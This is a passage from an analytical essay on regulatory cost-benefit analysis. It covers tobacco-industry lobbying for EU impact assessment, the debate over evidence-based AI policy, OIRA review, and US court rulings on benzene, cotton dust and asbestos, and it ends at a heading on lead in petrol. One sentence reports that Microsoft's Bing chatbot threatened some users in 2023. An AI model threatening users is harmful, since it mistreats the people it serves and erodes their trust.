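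Since 1986 the European Community had required a basic assessment of how new laws would affect business, though officials used it erratically. In February 1996, the law firm Covington & Burling suggested that BAT could press for a more demanding version with risk assessment built in. New laws would then have to "achieve significant risk reductions at reasonable cost".

Stuart Chalfen, a solicitor at British American Tobacco (BAT), wrote to other makers of regulated products. By autumn 1996 the company was in talks with Shell, British Petroleum, ICI, SmithKline Beecham and Zeneca, among others. The European Policy Centre, a well-regarded Brussels think tank, set up a Risk Assessment Forum for the group. Bayer, Dow and Coca-Cola also joined or attended its events. Charities and campaign groups in the think tank could not join the forum. The arrangement hid BAT's role well. David Byrne, the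 EU's health commissioner from 1999 to 2004, told the researchers that he would find it "shocking" if the think tank had been advocating for the tobacco industry.

The group first sought to add a binding requirement for cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment to the EU treaty, which governments were renegotiating in 1996 and 1997. It mainly lobbied Britain and Germany, which already liked the idea, and Ireland and the Netherlands, which held the EU presidency during the talks. Britain then proposed a protocol that became part of the Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in October 1997. Under the protocol, the Commission should consult widely before proposing laws and keep burdens on businesses and others "minimised and proportionate to the objective to be achieved".

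An internal BAT document called this an "important victory". According to the document, the purpose was to require governments to make a convincing case, before banning smoking in public, that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers and that a ban would bring significant health benefits.

The protocol mentions neither cost-benefit analysis nor impact assessment, so the companies had to persuade officials to interpret it as calling for them. In April 1998 BAT paid for a conference on risk that the British government officially sponsored. David Clark, the minister who agreed to the sponsorship, had earlier been a political adviser to BAT, though it is unclear whether he knew of the company's part in the event. In 2001 the forum, chaired by a BAT scientist, wrote a paper for a Commission pilot study of business impact assessment. From 2002 the Commission developed the broader impact assessment system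 that it now applies to nearly all proposals.

The papers show that BAT expected to benefit for most of the reasons on the critics' list. The accountants Ernst & Young told the company in 1997 that because official statistics were lacking, officials would rely on the industry's own and be more willing to talk to it. Advisers also told BAT that qualitative benefits are harder to assess than costs in money. In sales material that BAT kept on file, a consultancy explained that companies could use impact assessment to steer officials towards the data the companies preferred and to delay or block laws. Mandatory consultation also offered tobacco companies a way back into discussions from which health officials were increasingly excluding them.

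### "Sound science" in the United States

BAT recruited Steve Milloy as a main speaker for the 1998 conference. He ran The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, an American group with links to Philip Morris's campaign to discredit unwelcome research. The slogan "sound science" was hard to oppose, but the campaign used it to demand a standard of proof that the evidence on second-hand smoke would not meet.

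Congress passed the Data Quality Act in 2000 as a short provision in a large spending bill. The Act requires federal agencies to issue guidelines on the quality of the information they publish and lets affected parties request corrections. Jim Tozzi, a lobbyist and former White House budget official who had worked for Philip Morris, helped draft it. Wagner argued in *The "Bad Science" Fiction* that "good science" reforms missed the real problem and could seriously damage rulemaking. Wagner (2005) added in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality* that contests between interest groups subject studies to criticism without improving them, and that the judges and officials who must decide may lack the training to do so. The Act proved weaker in court than its opponents feared, as a federal appeals court held in 2006 that it gives private parties no enforceable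 right to have information corrected.

### How much BAT achieved

The documents leave little doubt about BAT's motive or effort, but they are weaker evidence that BAT caused the reform. The archive is incomplete, and managers reporting a success to colleagues have reason to exaggerate their part in it. Health charities helped fund the research, and the researchers state that they write from a public health perspective.

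Many others besides BAT wanted the reform. *Reconceptualising the commercial determinants of health* traces the EU's Better Regulation programme to deregulation under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. The European employers' federation supported cost-benefit analysis in 1995, before BAT had assembled its coalition. In their 2015 paper, Smith and colleagues accept that Britain may already have intended to propose wording like the protocol's, and that the EU's later focus on competitiveness might have produced a similar system without BAT. But two Commission officials told them that the interest in impact assessment came from the European Policy Centre, and the think tank's co-founder said that it got the idea from Chalfen.

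The 2010 paper concluded that BAT and its allies "fundamentally altered" how the EU makes policy. The later paper says it is too early to tell whether the companies have gained what they hoped for, and the evidence fits this view better. The Commission's system also covers social and environmental effects, so BAT did not get quite what it asked for, although reviewers find that economic effects receive the most attention.

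Later EU tobacco laws provide a rough test. Smith and colleagues reported that, by 2010, challenges based on impact assessment had delayed these laws but not blocked or significantly weakened them. The Commission began revising its main tobacco directive in 2009, and the process took over five years, according to *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*. The final law enlarged the picture warnings on packs, banned characterising flavours and regulated electronic cigarettes, but member states cut the proposed size of the warnings from 75% of the front and back of a pack to 65%.

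Researchers who studied the lobbying over that directive concluded that the EU's regulatory reforms let companies exert undue influence, according to *'Massive' tobacco industry third party lobbying for revised European Directive* (Medical Xpress, 2015). The companies probably softened and slowed the law, but the delay had other causes, including the resignation of health commissioner John Dalli in October 2012 amid bribery allegations. In Britain, tobacco companies opposed plain packaging with the kind of economic arguments that Better Regulation encourages, according to *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*. The government introduced plain packaging anyway in 2016.

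REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is better evidence of an effect. The chemical industry got legislators to weaken the requirement to replace the most hazardous substances, and Smith and colleagues think the industry's impact assessments played a crucial part. The industry also lobbied intensely in other ways, so nobody can say how much the assessments contributed.

The forum still exists under another name. *Why meta-regulation matters for public health* (2023) describes the forum's work as lobbying "one level up", on the procedure for making laws instead of on any one law. The forum lists its role in getting the EU to adopt an "innovation principle" among its achievements, though this is again a lobby group's own account of its influence.

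### Why some supporters of regulation want to keep the numbers

The American legal scholars Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore drew the opposite lesson from similar history in *Retaking Rationality* (2008). Presidents of both parties had kept cost-benefit review since 1981, but environmental groups mostly refused to take part, so industry shaped the method with little opposition. Among the resulting biases that Revesz and Livermore list, analysts counted a rule's harmful side effects but not its beneficial ones, and assumed that firms would never find cheaper ways to comply. Other analysts can correct these errors, and Revesz and Livermore expected corrected analyses to support stricter rules in many cases.

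The BAT papers partly support them. The health and environmental campaigners whom Smith and colleagues interviewed learned about Better Regulation only after the EU had adopted it. Charles Barker warned that other lobbies might take over the guidelines, which suggests that BAT would have had more difficulty if those lobbies had taken part.

Ackerman's *What should OIRA do?*, a submission to the White House office that reviews regulations, argues instead that laws such as the Clean Air Act brought substantial protection at affordable cost, and that economic analysis does not require a cost-benefit test.

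Revesz and Livermore have a good answer to hidden assumptions and to harms without numbers, since a well-informed opponent can expose both. Their answer is weaker on data and delay, because taking part costs money and doesn't give a campaign group access to a company's files. Improvements in method can also be reversed. In 2023, when Revesz ran the White House office, the government cut its standard discount rate to 2%, which gives future lives more weight, but the next administration restored the old guidance in 2025.

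Still, if outsiders refuse on principle to estimate AI risks, the developers' estimates will be the only ones a regulator sees.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Opponents of AI safety rules have often objected that there is too little evidence of harm. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, an investor, wanted no new kinds of rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects these statements and compares them with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

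Two members of this camp, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them, and that governments should not act on them. They may be right about the estimates, but a government that does nothing for that reason is treating an unquantified harm as zero.

The paper's main argument is that the available evidence is skewed. Developers choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. Waiting for better evidence therefore does not help much unless somebody makes developers produce it.

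The paper separates rules that restrict what developers may do from rules that make them document and report their activities. It accepts that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions, but argues that it is a reason to adopt reporting rules now. It proposes 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. The paper responds to the objection that these measures would lead to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

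The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, doctors had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the industry was denying it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes, so someone who asks for more evidence may simply want to know whether the risk is real. *Pitfalls* also criticises an article calling for evidence-based AI policy because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. The article should have disclosed them, but they do not make its argument wrong.

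The two sides have since moved closer. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of that article, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto. The report counts modelling, simulations and historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. It recommends greater transparency, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. California's SB 53 has since required some such disclosures.

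How much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model is still unsettled. Reporting rules will supply some of that evidence, but nine of the 15 measures in *Pitfalls* require developers to produce or commission documents, and only one of those nine requires somebody outside the company to assess the risk.

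## The case that AI rules should have to pass a cost-benefit test

People who want AI rules to pass a cost-benefit test say a regulator has enough evidence to impose a requirement only when it can show that the requirement will do more good than harm. They point out that caution can also kill people. Some patients die while a good drug is waiting for approval, but because nobody can name them, their deaths get less press coverage than those caused by a dangerous drug that a regulator approved.

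The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes such losses as the opportunity cost of AI regulation. In the short run they are lost output, and in the long run they are products that never appear because a rule discouraged their development.

Suppose the model in the earlier invented example would also save 1,000 lives a year by helping doctors with diagnoses. A rule delays its release by six months for extra tests, which lead to changes that remove all the added risk of attack. During the delay, 500 people die whom the model would have saved. If the model would have added 200 deaths a year without the changes, the rule prevents 100 deaths during the delay and 200 a year afterwards, so it takes two years after release to prevent as many deaths as the delay caused. If the model would have added only 20 deaths a year, reaching that point takes more than 24 years, and nobody will be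 using the model by then.

### The general argument and its application to AI

Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers what regulators should do when they can describe a disaster but can't say how likely it is. He argues that if they choose whichever option has the least bad worst case, they would eliminate the worst cases of AI but also very large gains in income, health and safety. A society that followed this rule for every conceivable catastrophe might also spend so much on the first few that it had nothing left for less terrible but far more likely harms. He notes that earlier writers recommended the rule for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly dated.

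A regulator can often decide with only rough numbers, using what is called break-even analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, Sunstein would adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, he would not ban a use of AI that does $500 million of harm and brings $600 million to $500 billion in benefits. Break-even analysis stops working when the ranges are very wide, for example when a technology might do no harm at all or might cause human extinction.

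The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to regulate AI only where a market has demonstrably failed and the benefits of regulating exceed the costs. It also wants agencies to estimate each rule's effect on innovation, and it wants AI rules to have an expiry date. The expiry date is a good idea regardless of the other proposals, because a safety test designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

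The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers rules for particular applications to general ones. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that general risk-management rules based on precaution do not suit large language models. Regulating by application would also make costs and benefits easier to estimate, because officials can count the people whom a faulty loan-screening tool turns away. It would do much less about biological weapons, since the danger comes from a model's general knowledge and no agency supervises the use of models to help make pathogens.

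Companies with a financial stake also make this argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, contends that many state AI bills impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits. But a California rule that prevented a pandemic would also benefit people outside California, so a fair calculation has to count benefits outside the state as well as costs.

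### How the American procedure works

US federal agencies have had to weigh costs and benefits since 1981, when President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 barred them from regulating unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which remains in force and requires only that the benefits "justify" the costs. It also states that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify.

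An agency that wants to make a major rule drafts it, analyzes its costs and benefits, and sends both the draft and the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House. OIRA may ask for changes or return the draft, and the agency can withdraw it. If the draft clears review, the agency publishes the proposal, takes public comments, and submits the final version for another review. After that, anyone the rule harms can usually challenge it in court. The full procedure applies mainly to "economically significant" rules, which include any with an effect of $100 million or more a year (OIRA, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, suggested that the office is powerful but little known (Romer, *Trump wants to change the way the White House handles government regulations*, 2025).

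Independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were exempt from this review until President Trump issued Executive Order 14215 in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not cover the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In May 2025, OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

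On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling covers the heads of most independent regulators. The president could now dismiss a commissioner who insisted on an AI rule that the White House disliked.

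Another order from early 2025, Executive Order 14192, requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation and to stay within a limit on regulatory costs. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of all new rules had to be well below zero. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* counts 646 deregulatory actions against five significant new regulations in the administration's first eight months, and claims savings of $211.8 billion. Its table omits the benefits lost by removing the old rules.

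Even the savings are doubtful. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 61% of them came from the Treasury, and that none of the Treasury's 118 actions changed a regulation. Most withdrew tax notices or declared old tax rulings obsolete, and many of those concerned laws that Congress had already repealed. The center did find a real slowdown in new rules. Agencies finalised 43 economically significant rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024, though outgoing administrations always hurry rules through in their last year. Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government announced plans to target another 702 rules and projected savings of $1.5 trillion.

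A cap on costs differs from a cost-benefit test. An AI safety rule that cost $300 million a year and prevented $1 billion of damage would easily pass a cost-benefit test. Under the 2025 order, the agency would still have to find ten things to deregulate and enough savings to stay within its cost cap. Anyone who supports cost-benefit tests for Sunstein's reasons should object to the order's requirements.

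### Could this procedure stop a frontier AI rule?

OIRA has no say over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice. It would matter if a federal agency tried to regulate frontier AI.

A 2024 study concluded, with little confidence, that requiring cost-benefit analysis probably wouldn't stop such a rule. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA's review, by Dudley's count, and OIRA returns fewer than 1%. Revesz and Livermore, the defenders of cost-benefit analysis discussed earlier, estimate that a typical administration loses about 30% of the court cases over its rules. The first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% by July 2019. If every rule ended up in court, a 6% withdrawal rate and a 30% loss rate would together stop about a third of them.

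The study reached a more optimistic conclusion because few of these failures seem to have much to do with cost-benefit analysis. Judges mostly look at whether the agency had the legal authority and followed the right procedure. When they do examine the analysis, they normally accept a disputed assumption if the agency gave a reason for it. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the regulator had not quantified that benefit. The court held that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". An agency could defend a reporting rule for AI developers in much the same way.

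Many of the analyses also have too little detail to support a decision. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. OIRA can't easily use an analysis against a rule if the analysis contains almost no numbers.

There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. The study relied heavily on conversations with a few people, and it could not measure how often an agency drops or weakens a rule before OIRA sees it, so the 6% leaves those cases out. It also found that OIRA often adjusts narrow technical rules based on the numbers, and a limit on a model's test score would be such a rule. Its main reason for optimism was that OIRA rarely holds up something the president wants, which doesn't help a rule the president doesn't want.

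In June 2024, soon after the study was completed, the Supreme Court ended "Chevron deference", under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges still use the separate ban on arbitrary decisions to review cost-benefit analyses. The change would mainly hurt an agency that based its AI rules on a statute older than the technology, because the agency would have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one, not just a reasonable one.

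The 2025 orders probably matter more. The study's prediction that independent agencies would have an easier time no longer holds, and the study described a new cap on costs as only a possibility. The cap from Trump's first term seems to have changed little. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined would probably have happened anyway. The current cap has coincided with far fewer major rules. The study's conclusion now holds, if at all, only under a president who wants to regulate AI.

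OIRA reviews only what agencies send it. If no agency proposes a rule against some catastrophe, nobody has to calculate the cost of doing nothing. Michael Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) argues that catastrophic risks have largely escaped cost-benefit analysis, more because of procedural reasons like this than because of flaws in the method.

### What AI rules cost

California has official cost estimates for two AI-related rules. One would make businesses assess the risks when they handle personal data in ways that threaten privacy. The other would make them tell people about automated systems that help decide on loans, housing and jobs, and let people opt out. Will Rinehart, an economist at AEI, explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) that the state's economists asked people in the industry and settled on 120 hours of work per business for the first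 risk assessment. At a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, that is $6,768.

It was not known how many of 52,326 businesses the rule would cover, so the first-year cost estimate of $207 million is the average of the costs for a quarter of them ($89 million), half ($177 million) and all ($354 million). Each later year was assumed to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

| California's draft rules | Risk assessments | Automated decisions |
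| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours per business, first year | 120 | 240 to 360 |
| Cost per business, first year | $6,768 | $21,874 to $32,810 |
| Total, first year | $207 million | $835 million |
| Total, each later year | $31 million to $62 million | $125 million to $250 million |
| Ten-year total that these inputs imply | $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion | $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion |
| Ten-year total that Rinehart gives | $4 billion to $7 billion | $18 billion to $28 billion |

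Rinehart's ten-year cost totals, discounted at 2%, are about ten times too high. Risk assessments would cost $207 million in one year and at most $62 million in each of the other nine, which is no more than $765 million even without discounting. The error looks unintentional, but it would mislead a legislator who saw only the totals. California narrowed both rules before adopting them, so the official figures apply to an earlier draft.

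Rinehart also suspects that the official hours are too low. He asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them estimated that the first risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours. This is weak evidence, because nothing shows that chatbots can estimate this better than people in the industry. He has stronger evidence from the Government Accountability Office, which found that one federal paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

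The 2021 dispute over the EU's AI Act was about which costs to count. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the hundreds of thousands of euros it takes to set up a quality-management system, the internal procedures a firm uses to check its products. Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, and said that including it was misleading, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*.

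Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law covers 1,000 firms and that a system costs each firm €300,000. The total for all of them is €300 million, but if 800 already have a system, the law adds only €60 million. The Commission was right to count only what the law adds, but some firms don't have a system, and they are likely to be the small and new ones. Leaving the item out treats their cost as zero.

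The same reasoning applies to both the costs and the benefits of frontier AI laws. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that it would require few changes to what most AI companies were already doing. If so, the law costs them little but also prevents little harm for now. It would mostly help by stopping a company from abandoning its safety plan later, when competition makes that attractive, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely a company is to do that.

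The paperwork for such a law costs little relative to the companies' revenue. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart had chatbots estimate the burden of an earlier version of the bill, and their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours per developer in the first year. Even if lawyers did all the work, at the hourly rate of $100.61 used in California's assessment, the highest estimate comes to about $283,000. That is less than 0.06% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the heaviest duties in California's law apply.

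### Weighing one guess against another

With ten developers, the highest of those estimates comes to $2.8 million a year. At the earlier value of $10 million per prevented death, the law would break even if it prevented one expected death every three and a half years. Delaying a model could add far more to the cost. If a model brings its users $10 billion of benefits a year (an invented figure), holding it back for a month costs them about $830 million, and the rule would have to prevent 83 expected deaths to offset that loss. RAND, a research institute, used similar logic in an October 2025 report on what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

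The case against strict AI rules depends mainly on the benefits that people would lose, and these are nearly as speculative as the catastrophes. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output (Crenshaw). Such a figure requires assumptions about how companies will respond and what they would otherwise have built, not just a count of paperwork hours. No one can check it directly, because no one will observe what would have happened in Colorado without the law.

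James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, warns AI policymakers against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing it over look good. A tiny chance of human extinction could justify almost any AI rule in the same way. The warning is fair, but an analyst who accepts it must also reject similar arguments against rules, such as the argument that a rule has a tiny chance of delaying the cure for every disease, which could defeat almost any rule.

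Waiting for better information can also favour either side. The International Center for Law & Economics stresses the value of learning more before regulating. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead models a regulator that can delay the product. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial decides whether to allow public release. In the model, this approach gives the best outcome for society, whereas a tax on expected harm does not, partly because the regulator cannot see how risky developers think their own systems are.

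Whether it is better to delay a rule or delay a release depends on what officials can undo. They can repeal a rule, but they can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime. They can order a company to switch off a model running on its own servers, but they can't recall one that people have already downloaded, or reverse a pandemic. This is a reason to ask for less proof before requiring a trial than before imposing a permanent ban, and even less when a release can't be reversed.

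Sunstein ends up close to this view. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI as a possible case. "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it", he writes. His version of the test would still be demanding for rules against cybercrime, where analysts have losses to count. But a developer could not use it to defeat a rule against biological attacks merely by pointing out that the regulator has no numerical estimate.

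## Whether cost-benefit tests have weakened safety rules

The United States is a good place to check whether cost-benefit tests weaken safety rules, because some of its statutes require officials to weigh costs, others forbid it, and courts have ruled on both kinds since the 1970s. Courts have struck down several rules because an agency's numerical estimate was missing or poorly done. But in at least one case, lead in petrol, a cost-benefit analysis led to a much stricter rule.

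### Benzene and cotton dust

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It did not estimate how many workers benzene would kill at the old limit, or how many deaths the new limit would prevent.

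Oil companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended the rule and then struck it down, partly because OSHA had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. In 1980 the Supreme Court also rejected the rule, by five votes to four, but the leading opinion gave a narrower reason, that OSHA may not tighten a limit until it finds that workers face a "significant risk" at existing levels. The opinion gave only two reference points, saying that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant and a one-in-a-billion chance would not be. Justice Powell would also have made OSHA compare costs with benefits, according to ELR's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, but the Court left that question open.

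The benzene case was about the size of the risk and who had to prove it. OSHA lost because it had no estimate of that risk. Its 1987 rule set the limit at 1 part per million again, this time with an estimate that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at the new one. The estimated risk at the old limit was almost a hundred times the level that the leading opinion had used as its example of a significant risk.

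The earlier figure of 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths from the delay comes from *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (Nicholson and Landrigan, 1989). The range is wide, but even 30 deaths is a lot when the delayed rule set the same limit as the original.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the Court caused. Nicholson and Landrigan call the 1978 data "strong but incomplete", and OSHA had better studies by 1987. But OSHA did not propose a new limit until December 1985, and estimating the risk would not have taken five years. President Reagan had taken office in 1981 promising less regulation, and an administration that wanted the rule could probably have restored it several years sooner.

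Some safety professionals dislike the significant-risk test itself. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) warns of "risk creep", in which accepting one death leads to accepting two, or a hundred. The 1987 limit gives this worry some support, since it left workers with about ten times the one-in-a-thousand risk. However, OSHA stopped there because it thought industry could not feasibly go lower, not because it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

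The year after the benzene decision, textile companies asked the Supreme Court to strike down OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. They argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits justified the cost, which the agency put at $656.5 million. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to three. It reasoned that Congress had already decided how to balance lives against money when it required OSHA to protect workers as far as was "feasible".

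OSHA had estimated the risk from cotton dust, which it had not done for benzene. It found that about 25% of workers would have at least mild byssinosis at a dust level of 500 micrograms per cubic metre, and 12.7% at the new limit of 200. The cotton dust rule survived because the law did not require a cost-benefit test and because OSHA had good risk numbers. So even people who oppose cost-benefit tests have a reason to want risk estimates.

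The benzene opinion also said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests without first finding a significant risk, partly because the results would show whether the agency's assumptions were right. In 1985, OSHA required health checks for workers at mills that process cottonseed. According to a Department of Justice brief, OSHA had found too little evidence of a significant risk there to justify a lower dust limit, but medical experts unanimously recommended the checks to protect vulnerable workers and gather evidence. An appeals court upheld the requirement. This is a legal precedent for the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments need less evidence for reporting rules than for restrictions.

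### Asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA ban a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk". Until 2016, it also required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 after discounting, and to cost $450 million to $800 million. That comes to between $2 million and $5 million per life saved, which was within the range the EPA then used to value a life.

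In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The court weighed the ban's costs and benefits product by product, and some of the results looked absurd.

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe | 3 | $128 million to $227 million | $43 million to $76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23 million to $34 million | $72 million to $106 million |
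| Coatings | 3.33 | $46 million to $181 million | $14 million to $54 million |
| Paper | 0.60 | $4 million to $5 million | $7 million to $8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207 million to $263 million | $6 million to $8 million |

The asbestos ban as a whole could pass a cost-benefit test even though the ban on asbestos pipe would fail it badly. This is a reasonable objection to banning the pipe, but it also means that whoever decides how finely to divide a rule can influence whether it passes. An AI developer could attack a package of safeguards in the same way, by asking what each one adds once the others are in place.

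Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA expected to prevent, at a much lower cost per life than the other banned products. The judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the companies had disputed only the EPA's figures. They rejected it because the EPA had not studied whether older cars would crash more often with asbestos-free replacement brakes, even though engineers it had commissioned raised doubts about their safety. The court also faulted the EPA for refusing to assess the cancer risk from substitutes, reasoning that a death counts the same whichever product causes it.

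The "least burdensome" requirement made the EPA's job much harder because the agency had to analyze every milder measure before it could impose a ban. The EPA had compared a complete ban only with no new regulation. The court held that it should have started with the mildest measure, such as a warning label, worked out the costs and benefits, and moved up one step at a time until it found an adequate one.

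The EPA had also weakened its own case. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, but the agency counted only the lives saved by 2000 and described lives saved later as "unquantified benefits". The court accepted that such benefits can decide a close case, but not that an agency can use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost. It objected that the EPA could have kept counting past 2000. That objection is fair, but it would not apply to a benefit that nobody can estimate, such as a slightly lower chance of an unprecedented attack.

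Nakayama (1992) praised the ruling as a case study in how judges can prevent wasteful regulation. That is probably right for the asbestos pipe. But the EPA did not go back and do the missing analysis, even for brakes. Rothschild (2024) describes how the agency gave up trying to ban chemicals under the Act, which people came to regard as ineffective. The ruling left in place the ban on new uses of asbestos (EPA, *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*) and the ban on old products that nobody in the United States was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued the rule in July 1989.

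The ruling may have led to fewer deaths than this suggests, at least from asbestos. American asbestos consumption has fallen by more than 99% since its peak in 1973, largely because of lawsuits and workplace limits. The ruling probably did more harm by leaving other chemicals unregulated, because few of them had attracted similar lawsuits.

### The chemicals law after 2016

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA still has to consider costs when it chooses how to address the risk. In 2024, 33 years after the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. The banned products include certain gaskets, replacement brakes and parts for making chlorine (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*).

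The new ban has survived in court, but the judges did not rule on the EPA's analysis. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because neither the industry groups nor the unions and health groups had proved that the rule harmed their members.

Two months earlier, the same court had thrown out the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and the risk finding behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court sharply criticised the EPA's risk assessment. The court held that the Act requires "substantial evidence", a higher standard than most laws set for agencies, and that the EPA can't play down contrary information without a very good reason. Yet the first Trump administration had itself found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses it examined,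 according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026).

Because costs are no longer part of the first decision, the argument has moved to the risk estimate. Companies don't need to show that a rule costs too much per life saved if they can persuade a court that the agency did not establish the risk properly. A law on AI catastrophes would be vulnerable to the same argument if it kept the "substantial evidence" standard, because there is much less evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe than about the risks of a common solvent.

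### A missing cost and a missing benefit

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) is the best-known case in which judges threw out a rule because of its economic analysis. The rule concerned company elections, not safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted it in 2010. It required companies to include on their ballots candidates for director nominated by shareholders who had held at least 3% of the votes for three years.

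A federal statute required the SEC to consider the effect of its rules on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued over an SEC rule that let some shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The dispute was over how much companies would spend fighting candidates they didn't want, a cost the SEC had acknowledged but not estimated. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck the rule down for this and for other weaknesses, including thin evidence that it would improve companies' performance. The SEC never reissued it, though most large companies later adopted similar arrangements under pressure from their shareholders.

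In 2013, the same court upheld the financial data-collection rule described in the previous section, although the regulator had not quantified the benefit. The laws and the judges differed, so the two cases do not establish a pattern, but they suggest that courts do not always treat an unquantified benefit as zero. An agency may be able to explain why it can't quantify the benefit of preventing a financial crisis, but it is in a weaker position if it ignores a cost that its opponents have raised.

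### Lead in petrol

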